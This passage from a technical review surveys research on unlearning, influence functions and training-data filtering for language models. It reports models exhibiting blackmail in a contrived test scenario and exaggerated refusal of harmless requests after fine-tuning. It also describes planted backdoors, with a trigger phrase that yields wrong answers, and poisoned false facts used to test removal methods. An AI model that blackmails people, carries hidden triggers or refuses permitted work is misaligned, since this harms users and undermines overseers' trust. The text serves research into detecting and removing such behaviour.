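where each v is a fixed list of numbers, called a value vector, and each m depends on the prompt. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo2-7B-Instruct and TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to remove a tenth of it.

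The researchers first compared three attribution methods with chance by updating either the top 10% of value vectors from each method or a random 10%. Activations scores a vector by how strongly it contributes to the module's output. MemFlex selects vectors whose gradients for forgetting and retaining point in different directions. WAGLE combines each weight with its gradients and penalizes likely damage to retained knowledge.

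Any method can make a model forget more by damaging it more, so they measured the whole trade-off. They blended the original and unlearned weights in 21 proportions and recorded how much of the forgotten and retained answers each blend could reconstruct. The area under the curve is larger when a model forgets more for the same loss of retained answers. On Llama, random vectors scored 0.529 and the attribution methods scored 0.491 to 0.525. On OLMo2, random vectors scored 0.582 and the attribution methods scored 0.508 to 0.542. Random vectors also did better on a second measure, the quality of forgetting once general usefulness had fallen by 5%.

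The margin over WAGLE on Llama was within the variation between random selections. When Lee and colleagues updated only 5% of vectors or used another unlearning method, WAGLE did slightly better on the area measure but remained worse on the second measure. Attribution gave no reliable advantage, but the methods might have failed to find where the facts were.

The main experiment removes that explanation:

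1. Train the model on the retain set only.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random, and teach the model the forget set by changing only those.
3. Unlearn the forget set by updating either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

Two models, four unlearning methods and two measures gave 16 comparisons. Updating the true location gave the better average in nine of them, and updating the random location did so in seven. None of the differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.3). A further test on invented personal records gave areas of 0.482 for the true location and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44).

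Lee and colleagues then trained each layer's feed-forward output to match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Updating the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the true location. They conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on one fixed set of parameters.

### Whether the studies conflict

The two results are compatible, mainly because the studies use "location" differently. Guo and colleagues compared stages of the computation. Lee and colleagues randomly sampled both the true location and the control from value vectors across the entire model, with a similar mix of early and late layers. Their design tests whether the exact vectors matter, but it could not show an advantage for updating the lookup stage.

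The studies also measured success differently. Lee and colleagues tested how much of the original answer a model could still produce, but did not try multiple-choice questions or relearning. When Guo and colleagues used ordinary prompts in their editing tasks, they too found little difference between locations, and the differences they report come from the harder tests. Both studies found that popular attribution methods did no better than simple alternatives, such as updating the whole model or a random subset.

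Updates to the wrong vectors can pass the easier tests by cancelling a fact, much as an edit in one layer can override what other layers add. If one value vector contributes 3 units towards an author's name and training makes another contribute −3, the module contributes 0 in total. But the name could return on a prompt that activates only the first vector, or after retraining that undoes the change to the second. Lee and colleagues' results don't show whether a fact was cancelled in this way or removed.

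In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to memorize details of invented people, storing each group's details in its own random 5% of the weights. Three existing unlearning methods changed those weights hardly more than any others, scoring between 0.500 and 0.516 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect targeting. One of them, SimNPO, still suppressed most of the answers it was meant to remove, even when questions were paraphrased, but it lowered the larger model's MMLU scores by 25 to 31 percentage points.

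The researchers compared these with a method that was given the weights to update. It suppressed the answers at least as well in most cases and lowered the larger model's MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other people and asked for the forgotten details 200 times. The method given the weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on phone and driving licence numbers.

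Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise targeting leads to real erasure. But the informed method also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so either difference could explain the results. To separate them, a study would need to apply the same objective to an equally large random set of weights and then run the relearning attack. Boglioni and colleagues did not include this control in their relearning tests. Lee and colleagues did run it, but they did not follow it with the attack.

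### Choosing parameters by the effect of the update

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parameters that store a fact are the best ones to update when unlearning it. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through either the model's own weights or a small set of added weights (LoRA). An attribution score identified almost perfectly which set held a fact, at 0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They then tried to unlearn 36 facts through each set. Updating the added weights worked better for 35 of the 36, so the set that held the fact was the better one to update for only 17.

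In a comparison of ten methods for selecting which parameters to change, the success of random selection depended on the dataset. On data based on TOFU, it ranked third under two unlearning objectives when methods were scored by forgetting minus damage. On LACUNA, it ranked ninth under one objective and last under the other. A developer could not assume from the TOFU results that attribution is useless in general, or from the LACUNA results that it helps in general.

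Qian and colleagues propose scoring parameters by the predicted effects of the planned update:

score = (forgetting − larger of the two kinds of damage) / size of unrelated changes.

Damage here means predicted harm to retained knowledge and to other protected behaviour, and it counts as zero if both predictions are favourable. All the predictions are first-order estimates. Like the gradient-based choice of layers for editing, this matches the score to the intervention, but the gains are uneven. On the TOFU-based data, selection by this score beat random selection by only 0.003 and 0.002. On LACUNA, a version that could revise its selection during training beat the chosen rivals under two objectives but did worse than five of eight rivals under a third.

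Developers who control the original training can avoid searching the model's parameters for a fact afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to designated parameters as the model learns it. Recovering that knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. After a standard unlearning method, recovery took 50 steps. The developer has to decide what to isolate before training, so the method doesn't help with facts that someone later decides to remove.

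## Deleting the fine-tuning examples with the highest influence scores

A developer can look for the source of an unwanted behaviour in the training data rather than in the model's parameters. The usual method is to rank the training examples by influence score, delete those that seem to have encouraged the behaviour, and retrain the model. This works only if the ranking predicts the effect of retraining without those examples, but influence scores estimate the effect of a much smaller change.

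### From a tiny change in weight to a score

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize J(θ), the average loss over n examples. Suppose a developer gives one example z a small extra weight ε. Training then minimizes

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The influence score follows in three steps:

1. At a minimum, the gradient is zero. The new term adds ε∇L(z, θ) to the gradient, so the parameters must move until the gradient of J cancels it.
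2. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient of J by approximately HΔ. Here H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Setting HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0 gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
3. If f measures the behaviour of interest, it changes by approximately ∇f(θ) · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

I(z) = −∇f(θ) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

A positive score means that giving the example slightly more weight should strengthen the behaviour. Each of the n examples starts with a weight of 1/n, so deleting one means changing its weight by ε = −1/n, and the predicted change in the behaviour is −I(z)/n, where I(z) is the example's score.

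A model with one parameter, θ, shows how accurate this prediction is. The training data are the numbers 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from θ. Training gives the average, θ = 4. H is 1, and the gradient for one of the tens is 4 − 10 = −6, so that ten's influence on θ is 6. Deleting it should lower θ by 6/5 = 1.2, to 2.8, but the average of the other four numbers is 2.5. Adding the predictions for both tens gives a fall of 2.4, to 1.6, but deleting both actually lowers θ to 0. The direction is right in both cases, but the error grows from 0.3 to 1.6.

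For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. EK-FAC, a common method for language models, handles each layer separately and assumes a simple structure within it.

### What deletion adds

Deleting one example from a large dataset is a small change, so the example's influence score can predict the effect very well. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) compared such predictions with actual retraining for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, and the two matched closely.

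Correcting a behaviour usually means deleting many examples at once. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of training examples were strongly correlated on several real datasets, even where the predicted sizes of the effects were far off. A developer could use influence scores to choose between groups, but not to predict how large the effect of a deletion would be. The paper also showed that the correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general.

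Neural networks often break the link between the score and retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources, three of which dominate:

- Retraining normally starts from new random weights, while the score describes training that continues from the finished model. A network has many good solutions, and the two procedures can end in different ones.
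- To make H invertible, researchers add a damping term, which in effect penalizes moving far from the current parameters. Retraining has no such penalty.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Part of the change after retraining then comes from training for longer, not from the missing example.

The other two sources, the straight-line approximation and the approximate inversion of H, are calculation errors, but for most networks they were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence scores accurately measure something other than what people usually want to know. If so, a better algorithm for computing the scores would do little to improve predictions of what happens when examples are deleted.

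Retraining is also random. *f-INE* (2025) reports that changing only the random seed or the order of the data can considerably change an example's influence score, so deleting high-scoring examples may not have a predictable effect. Measuring the true effect of a single deletion takes many training runs. To measure it for 50 examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models. With each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the examples.

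### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples with extreme influence scores are good targets for intervention. They fine-tuned four open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on 64,000 examples of instructions and responses. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They measured it by the average log-probability each model gave to suitable refusals of 300 such questions, and used EK-FAC to estimate each training example's influence on this measure.

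They then took 1,600 examples, 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. They called the examples with the highest scores "supposedly helpful", since more weight on them should increase abstention, and those with the lowest scores "supposedly harmful". One helpful example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. One harmful example is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar or whether the model doesn't know, with a confident comparison as the response.

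Luo and colleagues tried three interventions on each set and retrained the model each time, with the data in the same order. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses as either generic refusals or generic statements of willingness to help. They also ran a matched random control for each intervention.

Deletion and upweighting, the interventions that the influence score is supposed to describe, had weak, unstable effects on abstention, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Changing the weight by other amounts or changing the number of examples to 800 or 3,200 did not produce the expected pattern, and in several cases the larger number of examples moved the model further in the wrong direction.

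Rewriting responses as refusals raised abstention, and rewriting them as statements of willingness lowered it. Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training on the refusals.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
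|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting examples selected by influence score as refusals taught the models much more about abstention than rewriting random examples did. Each rewriting condition gave every model 1,600 new refusals, so the difference is due to which examples were rewritten. However, the models became somewhat too cautious. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 67.7% after the harmful examples were rewritten, although overall accuracy hardly changed.

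The same examples can be poor targets for deletion but good targets for rewriting. Suppose an example's original response pushes the model towards abstention with a strength of 0.1, and a refusal would push with a strength of 2. Deleting the example changes the total by −0.1 and doubling its weight changes it by +0.1, but replacing the response with a refusal changes it by +1.9. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recalculated the scores with the new responses. All the scores rose sharply, and those of the harmful examples changed sign.

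As Luo and colleagues point out, the influence score predicts the effect of giving more or less weight to an example's existing response, so rewriting that response doesn't test the prediction. The results also give little support for relying on the score's sign. Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking increased abstention, and on OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by the size of their scores regardless of sign worked about as well as using the sign. The scores seem to have identified instructions relevant to abstention, without reliably showing whether the original responses increased or decreased it.

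Luo and colleagues tested whether several methods that need less compute could find relevant examples as well as influence scores do. When they rewrote the selected examples, selecting by influence score had larger and more lasting effects than selecting by loss, gradient size or TRAK, another attribution method. A probe trained to detect unanswerable questions from the model's activations came closest. It was about as good at choosing responses to replace with statements of willingness, but much worse at choosing where to put refusals, probably because many of the examples it picked already contained a refusal. The influence ranking computed on the smallest model also generally beat random selection on the other three models, so a developer may not need to compute scores for a large model.

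### The same comparison for safety refusals

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, this time with refusal of dangerous requests as the target behaviour. The table shows three of their ten benchmark scores, and higher scores are better. WildJailbreak and HarmBench test responses to harmful requests, while XSTest is designed to detect exaggerated caution.

| Change to the examples | Examples chosen | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | HarmBench | XSTest |
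|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | "Harmful" | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | "Helpful" | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Weight doubled | "Harmful" | 0.784 | 0.863 | 0.544 |
| Weight doubled | "Helpful" | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Weight doubled | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewritten to refuse | "Harmful" | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
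| Rewritten to refuse | "Helpful" | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | "Harmful" | 0.471 | 0.584 | 0.420 |
| Rewritten to comply | "Helpful" | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Deleting the harmful examples should have made the model safer, and deleting the helpful ones should have made it less safe. On WildJailbreak, each deletion lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.784. On HarmBench, the highest score came from doubling the weight of the harmful examples, which should have made the model worse. The differences are small, and Luo and colleagues give no margins of error, so these results may be noise. Filtering experiments published in July 2026 also found little advantage over random deletion.

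Rewriting the helpful examples as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for random examples. But it also lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the model refusing harmless requests. Rewriting the same examples to encourage compliance also lowered XSTest to 0.252, so excessive refusal is evidently not the only thing that can lower the score. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at WildJailbreak would have missed a serious side effect.

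Rewriting responses to encourage compliance made the model much less safe, but the choice of examples mattered more on HarmBench than on WildJailbreak. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples lowered the score to 0.346, almost as far as rewriting the helpful examples did. On HarmBench, rewriting random examples lowered the score only to 0.631, compared with 0.416 for the helpful examples.

### Exact influence scores that disagree

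*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* uses the term "specification mismatch" for a difference in the chosen behaviour measure, intervention or training process. An approximation error, by contrast, is a wrong estimate of the quantity the score is meant to measure.

To separate the two, the researchers trained a logistic regression on 20,000 images of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. This model has a single best solution, so they could accurately compute the true effect of each intervention. They changed one part of the specification at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

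- **Behaviour:** A ranking by effect on the loss had an agreement of 0.747 with a ranking by the right answer's lead over its strongest rival. Its agreement with a ranking by the right answer's raw output, or logit, was only 0.408.
- **Intervention:** Deletion agreed almost perfectly with a very small increase in weight, at 0.980, but less well with a large one, at 0.771.
- **Training process:** One step of further training agreed well with five steps, at 0.957. It had almost no agreement, at 0.043, with the effect of re-optimizing the model after a tiny change in weight.

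Influence functions use the re-optimization from the last comparison, while many faster methods use a single step. On this dataset, the two kinds of method would choose largely different examples even if neither made any errors.

The 0.980 agreement, which seems to favor deletion, comes from a model that meets the assumptions behind influence functions. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the agreement between deletion and increased weight was −0.052 for one increase and 0.060 for a larger one. The predicted directions matched for only 5 to 11% of examples, far less often than chance. One likely reason is the unfinished training that Bae and colleagues describe. If re-optimizing the network changes the loss in much the same way whether an example gains weight or is deleted, the two interventions will appear to have the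 same effect when they should have opposite ones.

### Removing a planted backdoor

The researchers also tested deletion on a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, the prompt contained both a phrase like "Review Set Alpha" and a trigger about a "calibration protocol", and the response gave a wrong answer. Another 500 contained the trigger in a different context and gave the right answer, so an attribution method could not succeed just by flagging every example with the trigger. After training, the backdoor worked on 80.9% of new prompts that contained both the phrase and the trigger.

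They then ranked the examples, deleted the top 500 and retrained. TracIn, the most successful method, multiplies the gradient of the behaviour by the gradient of the training example at several points during training and adds up the results. Gradient similarity multiplies them only for the finished model, and LESS is a refined version of gradient similarity. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

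| How the 500 deleted examples were chosen | Poisoned examples deleted (%) | Backdoor success after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.5 | 80.9 |
| Gradient similarity, answer logit | 22.3 | 79.5 |
| LESS, loss on the whole response | 11.3 | 62.0 |
| TracIn, loss on the explanation | 11.3 | 79.5 |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 50.3 | 56.3 |
| TracIn, lead of the answer over its rivals | 74.7 | 5.1 |
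| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3 | 5.3 |
| All the poisoned examples | 100.0 | 5.0 |

Attribution worked when it used the right behaviour measure, the answer logit. Deleting the examples that TracIn scored highest on this measure reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5.3%, almost the same as deleting every poisoned example, and accuracy on clean questions hardly changed. About 80 poisoned examples remained in the data, but they were too few to teach the backdoor.

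The same method failed when it used the loss on the explanation. The poisoned responses gave a normal explanation followed by the wrong answer, so the explanation showed no sign of the attack. Averaging the loss over the whole response reduced the weight of the few words that gave the wrong answer, and TracIn found only half of the poisoned examples.

The result for LESS shows why one retraining run is not enough. Its deletions removed barely more poisoned examples than random deletions did, but the average success rate fell to 62.0%. The standard deviation over the three runs was 29.4 points, which would be consistent with two runs near 80% and one near 28%. A developer who saw only the run with the lowest success rate might have concluded that the deletion worked.

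The best behaviour measure also depends on the method. In another experiment, the researchers mislabelled 20% of the training images in CIFAR-10, deleted the 10% of the data that seemed most harmful, and retrained. With TracIn, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when they used the logit and by 1.1 when they used the loss. With an influence function, it rose by 0.1 points for the logit, 1.4 for the loss and 2.2 for the right answer's lead. Deleting data at random lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The researchers could identify the best combination because they knew which labels were wrong. A developer would have to retrain with several combinations and compare the results.

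### Removing planted false facts

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report a similar success with false facts in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution. They chose 20 common answers and replaced each with a false one, such as "Canada" for "Italy", in half of the training examples where the original answer was correct. After fine-tuning, a model might say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, although the question of where he died was not in the training data. They collected the test questions on which a model gave the planted answer in all five attempts, deleted the ten top-ranked training examples for each altered answer, and retrained the model.

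In Llama-3.1-8B, deletion guided by gradient similarity reduced the rate of planted answers on these questions to 1.0%. The rate was 23.0% with LESS, 27.3% with a keyword search, and 32.5% with Grad-Dot, a simpler gradient method. Gradient similarity also worked best on Llama-3.2-1B, leaving 10.2%. On Pythia-1B, an older small model, it left 12.7%, compared with 12.4% for LESS and 17.9% for the keyword search. Attribution usually did better than the keyword search, and on the largest model gradient similarity did so by a wide margin.

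It is less clear how much of the fall from 100% came from deletion, because Jiao and colleagues did not include random deletion as a control. They also chose questions on which the original model always gave the planted answer, so retraining on exactly the same data might have lowered the rate. This matters most for the small models, which originally gave planted answers to only 9 to 14% of all the test questions. The training set contained roughly 1,240 false examples, and ten deletions for each of 20 answers could have removed at most 200 of them. With so much false data left, a fall to 1.0% is surprising, and a second retraining run would have been a useful check. The comparison between methods is stronger evidence than the fall, because every method was tested on the same questions.

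Jiao and colleagues also tested true facts, each supported by ten examples in the data. For Llama-3.1-8B, keyword search ranked 86.6% of these examples in its top 50, compared with 3.6% for LESS. But after retraining without the top ten examples from keyword search, the model still gave the right answer 39.3% of the time, compared with 29.3% after retraining without the top ten from LESS. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that attribution can find examples that affect the model without stating the fact. It could also mean that the examples LESS chose were important for answering questions in general, which a test on unrelated facts would have revealed.

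### Why planted facts may be easier to remove

Deletion worked for a backdoor and apparently for false facts, but not for abstention or refusal. These experiments used different models, data and methods, so the type of behaviour may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a planted fact is an easier target in several ways.

A rule learned from poisoned examples usually has no other source. Nothing in a model's earlier training would teach it to give wrong answers when it reads about a calibration protocol, so the rule has little support once most of the poisoned examples are gone. But many kinds of example can teach a model to decline questions, and so can its original training. If 10,000 of Luo and colleagues' 64,000 examples each encouraged abstention slightly, deleting 1,600 of them would leave 84% of the support in place. The remaining support may be enough to produce the same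 behaviour, as in the max(x1, x2) example.

Source documents are also harder to find when many of them teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, and varied the number of documents (N) that taught each one. They then measured what share of a fact's N documents appeared among the N with the highest scores. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK, and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents written in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

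Part of the cause was the usual loss function, which multiplies the gradient for each word by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. When a model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 for the fact's key word, so that word adds almost nothing to the document's score. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which improved the results of several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. Researchers can therefore reduce some of the difficulty with repeated facts by correcting current methods. But the experiment measured only whether the methods found the documents, and finding 50 documents is easier than finding every example that makes a model slightly more cautious.

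A planted fact is also easier to measure than abstention. The backdoor produced one specific answer, so measuring success only required measuring that answer. Luo and colleagues had to use the probability of 300 short refusals as a proxy for abstention, which may not capture everything that makes a model decline a question.

Jiao and colleagues' experiment on unsafe training data lies between these cases, because they knew which examples were unsafe but the behaviour was a general willingness to help with harmful requests. They added fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 ordinary ones. For each method, they then deleted the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe and retrained. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, deletion guided by LESS led to fewer fully harmful responses than deletion guided by any of the other three methods, one of which was a classifier trained to detect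 unsafe content.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, however. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the share of fully harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.7% to 22.7% after the examples that LESS scored highest were deleted. The share was 32.0% for a model that had never seen the unsafe examples, so the deletion can't account for the whole drop. On JailbreakBench, the share rose from 60.0% to 74.0% when the deleted examples were chosen by the similarity of their activations. Changes of ten points or more may therefore come from retraining alone.

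The unsafe examples also became harder to find when the ordinary data included safe refusals of similar requests. On a scale where 1 is perfect, LESS's score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.627 to 0.372, while the best safety classifier's score barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. Real fine-tuning data often contains such refusals, and deleting them by mistake could make the model less safe.

Even so, influence scores can find data that matters for a diffuse ability. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used them to look for sentences that help a language model learn 15 grammatical patterns without containing the patterns themselves. In all 75 pairs of models, removing these sentences before retraining lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random group did. The extra drop was smaller but still present when the researchers removed a different-sized set. The matched control and the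 number of comparisons let them detect an effect that one retraining run might have hidden. But they were looking for a drop in accuracy, and a developer trying to eliminate a behaviour needs it to disappear.

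## Filtering out the data suspected of causing a behaviour

Influence scores are one way to decide which training data to delete. A developer could also train a probe to pick out suspicious examples, or have another language model look for them. If deletion fails only because influence scores identify the wrong examples, a better selection method should fix it. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested several methods and published the results as *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*.

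### Seven behaviours of one assistant

The experiments used OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it on general text, then "mid-trained" it on 100 billion tokens focused on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations then turned it into an assistant. Rosser and Lee started from the mid-trained model and ran a scaled-down version of the fine-tuning, training a LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official data.

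They chose seven behaviours that differed between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models and wrote 100 test questions for each. They then scored every training example for each behaviour in four ways:

- EK-FAC influence scores.
- A probe trained to separate invented answers that showed the behaviour strongly from answers that lacked it.
- An activation method, which checks whether fine-tuning changed the model's activations on the example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour.
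- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which read each example and rated it from −5 to 5.

For each method, they deleted the top 10% of examples in one run and the top 25% in another, and each time retrained from the same mid-trained model. As a control, they deleted the same number of examples at random. They also trained models on the coding examples alone.

| Behaviour | Deleting the top 10% or 25%, compared with random deletion | Training on coding examples alone |
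|---|---|---|
| Bold text and other formatting | No clear advantage | Appears, less strongly |
| Presenting both sides | No clear advantage | Appears |
| Citing ethical frameworks | No clear advantage, apart from one failed run | Appears |
| Politically liberal answers | No clear advantage | Appears |
| Answers favourable to China's government | No clear advantage | Appears |
| Telling users their feelings are valid | No clear advantage | Appears, less strongly |
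| Refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user | Clearly larger reduction | Does not increase |

The most surprising result is that the model told users their feelings were valid just as often after 10% of the data was deleted as before. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", so the deletion was about fifty times as large as it needed to be to remove them all.

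In one run, deleting data selected with the probe seemed to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks. But that model also behaved like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviours, so the fine-tuning had failed to produce an assistant. A developer who measured only the target behaviour would have counted this run as a success.

Refusal was the exception, as the probe and the language model found examples whose deletion reduced it more than random deletion did. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of these examples to the coding data, refusal returned. Luo and colleagues had found that deleting examples by influence score had little effect on refusal, but they deleted only 2.5% of their data. The coding-only result suggests that refusal is easier to remove than the other behaviours because coding examples don't teach it, so fewer other examples can take the place of the deleted ones.

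### Checking that the methods can find bad data

The methods might have failed because they were poor at finding the relevant examples. To check, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Only the risky advice caused emergent misalignment, so they knew the source of the behaviour and could remove it. They then used each method to delete 6,000 examples.

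| How the 6,000 deleted examples were chosen | Bad examples deleted (%) | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72 |
| Random | 50.3 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 70.8 | 12.15 |
| Activation method | 67.6 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 76.4 | 2.65 |
| Language model | 97.3 | 0.00 |
| Known labels | 100.0 | 0.00 |

The language model and the probe worked well here, so something else probably caused their failure on the assistant behaviours. Filtering with EK-FAC removed slightly more bad examples than filtering with the activation method, but left twice as much misalignment. Either some bad examples matter much more than others, or the results of retraining vary a lot from run to run.

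The test is easier than the main experiment because half of the data came from a single harmful source, and the method could delete exactly that amount. The instructions to the language model may also have suited this test better. They were to ignore an example's topic, look for signs such as deference and uncritical compliance, and give ordinary helpful answers a zero. These instructions seem poorly suited to finding bold text, but that can't explain why the other three methods also failed.

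### Removing the bold text

Bold text is the easiest of the seven behaviours to find because pairs of asterisks mark it in the training data. Rosser and Lee therefore skipped attribution and removed the asterisks, leaving the examples otherwise unchanged. After retraining, the share of answers containing bold text did not fall.

Suppose that fine-tuning mainly makes the model act as an assistant, that any 5,000 examples are enough to do this, and that the model had already learned during mid-training that assistants use bold. Deleting 2,500 or even 6,250 of the 25,000 examples would leave at least 18,750, which is far more than enough, so the model would still use bold whichever examples the developer deleted. Removing the asterisks from the examples wouldn't prevent this either, because the examples would still make the model act as an assistant.

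A reader's quick replication, done with Claude's help, weakens this example. The reader reports that Rosser and Lee had removed bold only from the coding data, and that removing it from the right data did reduce bold in the answers. If so, the original result is less surprising, because a model trained on unformatted answers only for coding problems is unlikely to change how it formats advice or explanations.

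The reader also could not reproduce the baseline. In the original experiment, bold text appeared in 29% of answers before fine-tuning and 96% after. When the reader used a chat format for the prompts, the rate before fine-tuning was 69%. If the rate after fine-tuning were still 96%, fine-tuning would account for a rise of 27 percentage points instead of 67, and the right prompt alone would produce much of the behaviour. The reader suggested that different test questions might explain the difference and warned that the replication could contain subtle errors. Until someone repeats both versions on the same questions, the bold experiment is weak evidence that removing a pattern from the data cannot work.

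### Taught by fine-tuning or already present

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for their results. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the data, or mid-training may already have taught them as part of an assistant persona that fine-tuning brings out. Under either explanation, deleting a tenth of the examples should have little effect on the behaviours, so they needed other tests to tell the two apart.

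They started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," and kept only the answers usable as an assistant's reply. This brought the model closer to the fine-tuned model on all seven behaviours and closed the gap entirely on some, though a noticeable gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal. In another test, they cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had both models continue them. Most behaviours appeared in the mid-trained model's continuations too. Validating feelings and refusal seemed to come from fine-tuning, yet filtering affected only refusal, so an origin before fine-tuning cannot fully explain why filtering failed.

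Mid-training was a plausible source of the behaviours because it included Tulu 3, a collection of example conversations that the developers later adapted for the fine-tuning data. Even if an example was deleted from the fine-tuning set, the model might already have trained on a similar one. To avoid this, Rosser and Lee repeated key experiments from a checkpoint that had finished pretraining but not mid-training. They had to train this model four times as long before it behaved as a coherent assistant, and it then showed mostly the same behaviours.

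They reran the deletions for presenting both sides and validating feelings. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings when they deleted 10% of the data. Training on coding data alone also reproduced less of the full assistant's behaviour. Both changes would be expected if mid-training had been supplying a substitute. However, models that scored lower on the target behaviours often scored lower as assistants too, which could account for some of the improvement in filtering.

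Vetter and colleagues reached a similar view of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on human-written documents linked to misaligned personas did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from those documents did. They suggest, as one interpretation, that the pairs attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant instead of teaching a new one.

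Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* provides more direct evidence of substitution. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when the training used OLMo's original answers to the same prompts.

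They then looked for small groups of prompts responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they found 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail and 540 role-play prompts. The attribution was right in that changing those answers changed the behaviour. But the researchers say that adjacent behaviour "leaks in" after deletion, whereas a replacement answer teaches the model what to do instead. Luo and colleagues' results with rewriting fit this explanation.

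Google DeepMind also found that blackmail had many possible sources. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that either model refused, less than 1% of the data, was enough to increase blackmail. A developer who deleted only the role-play prompts would have left these 89 prompts in place.

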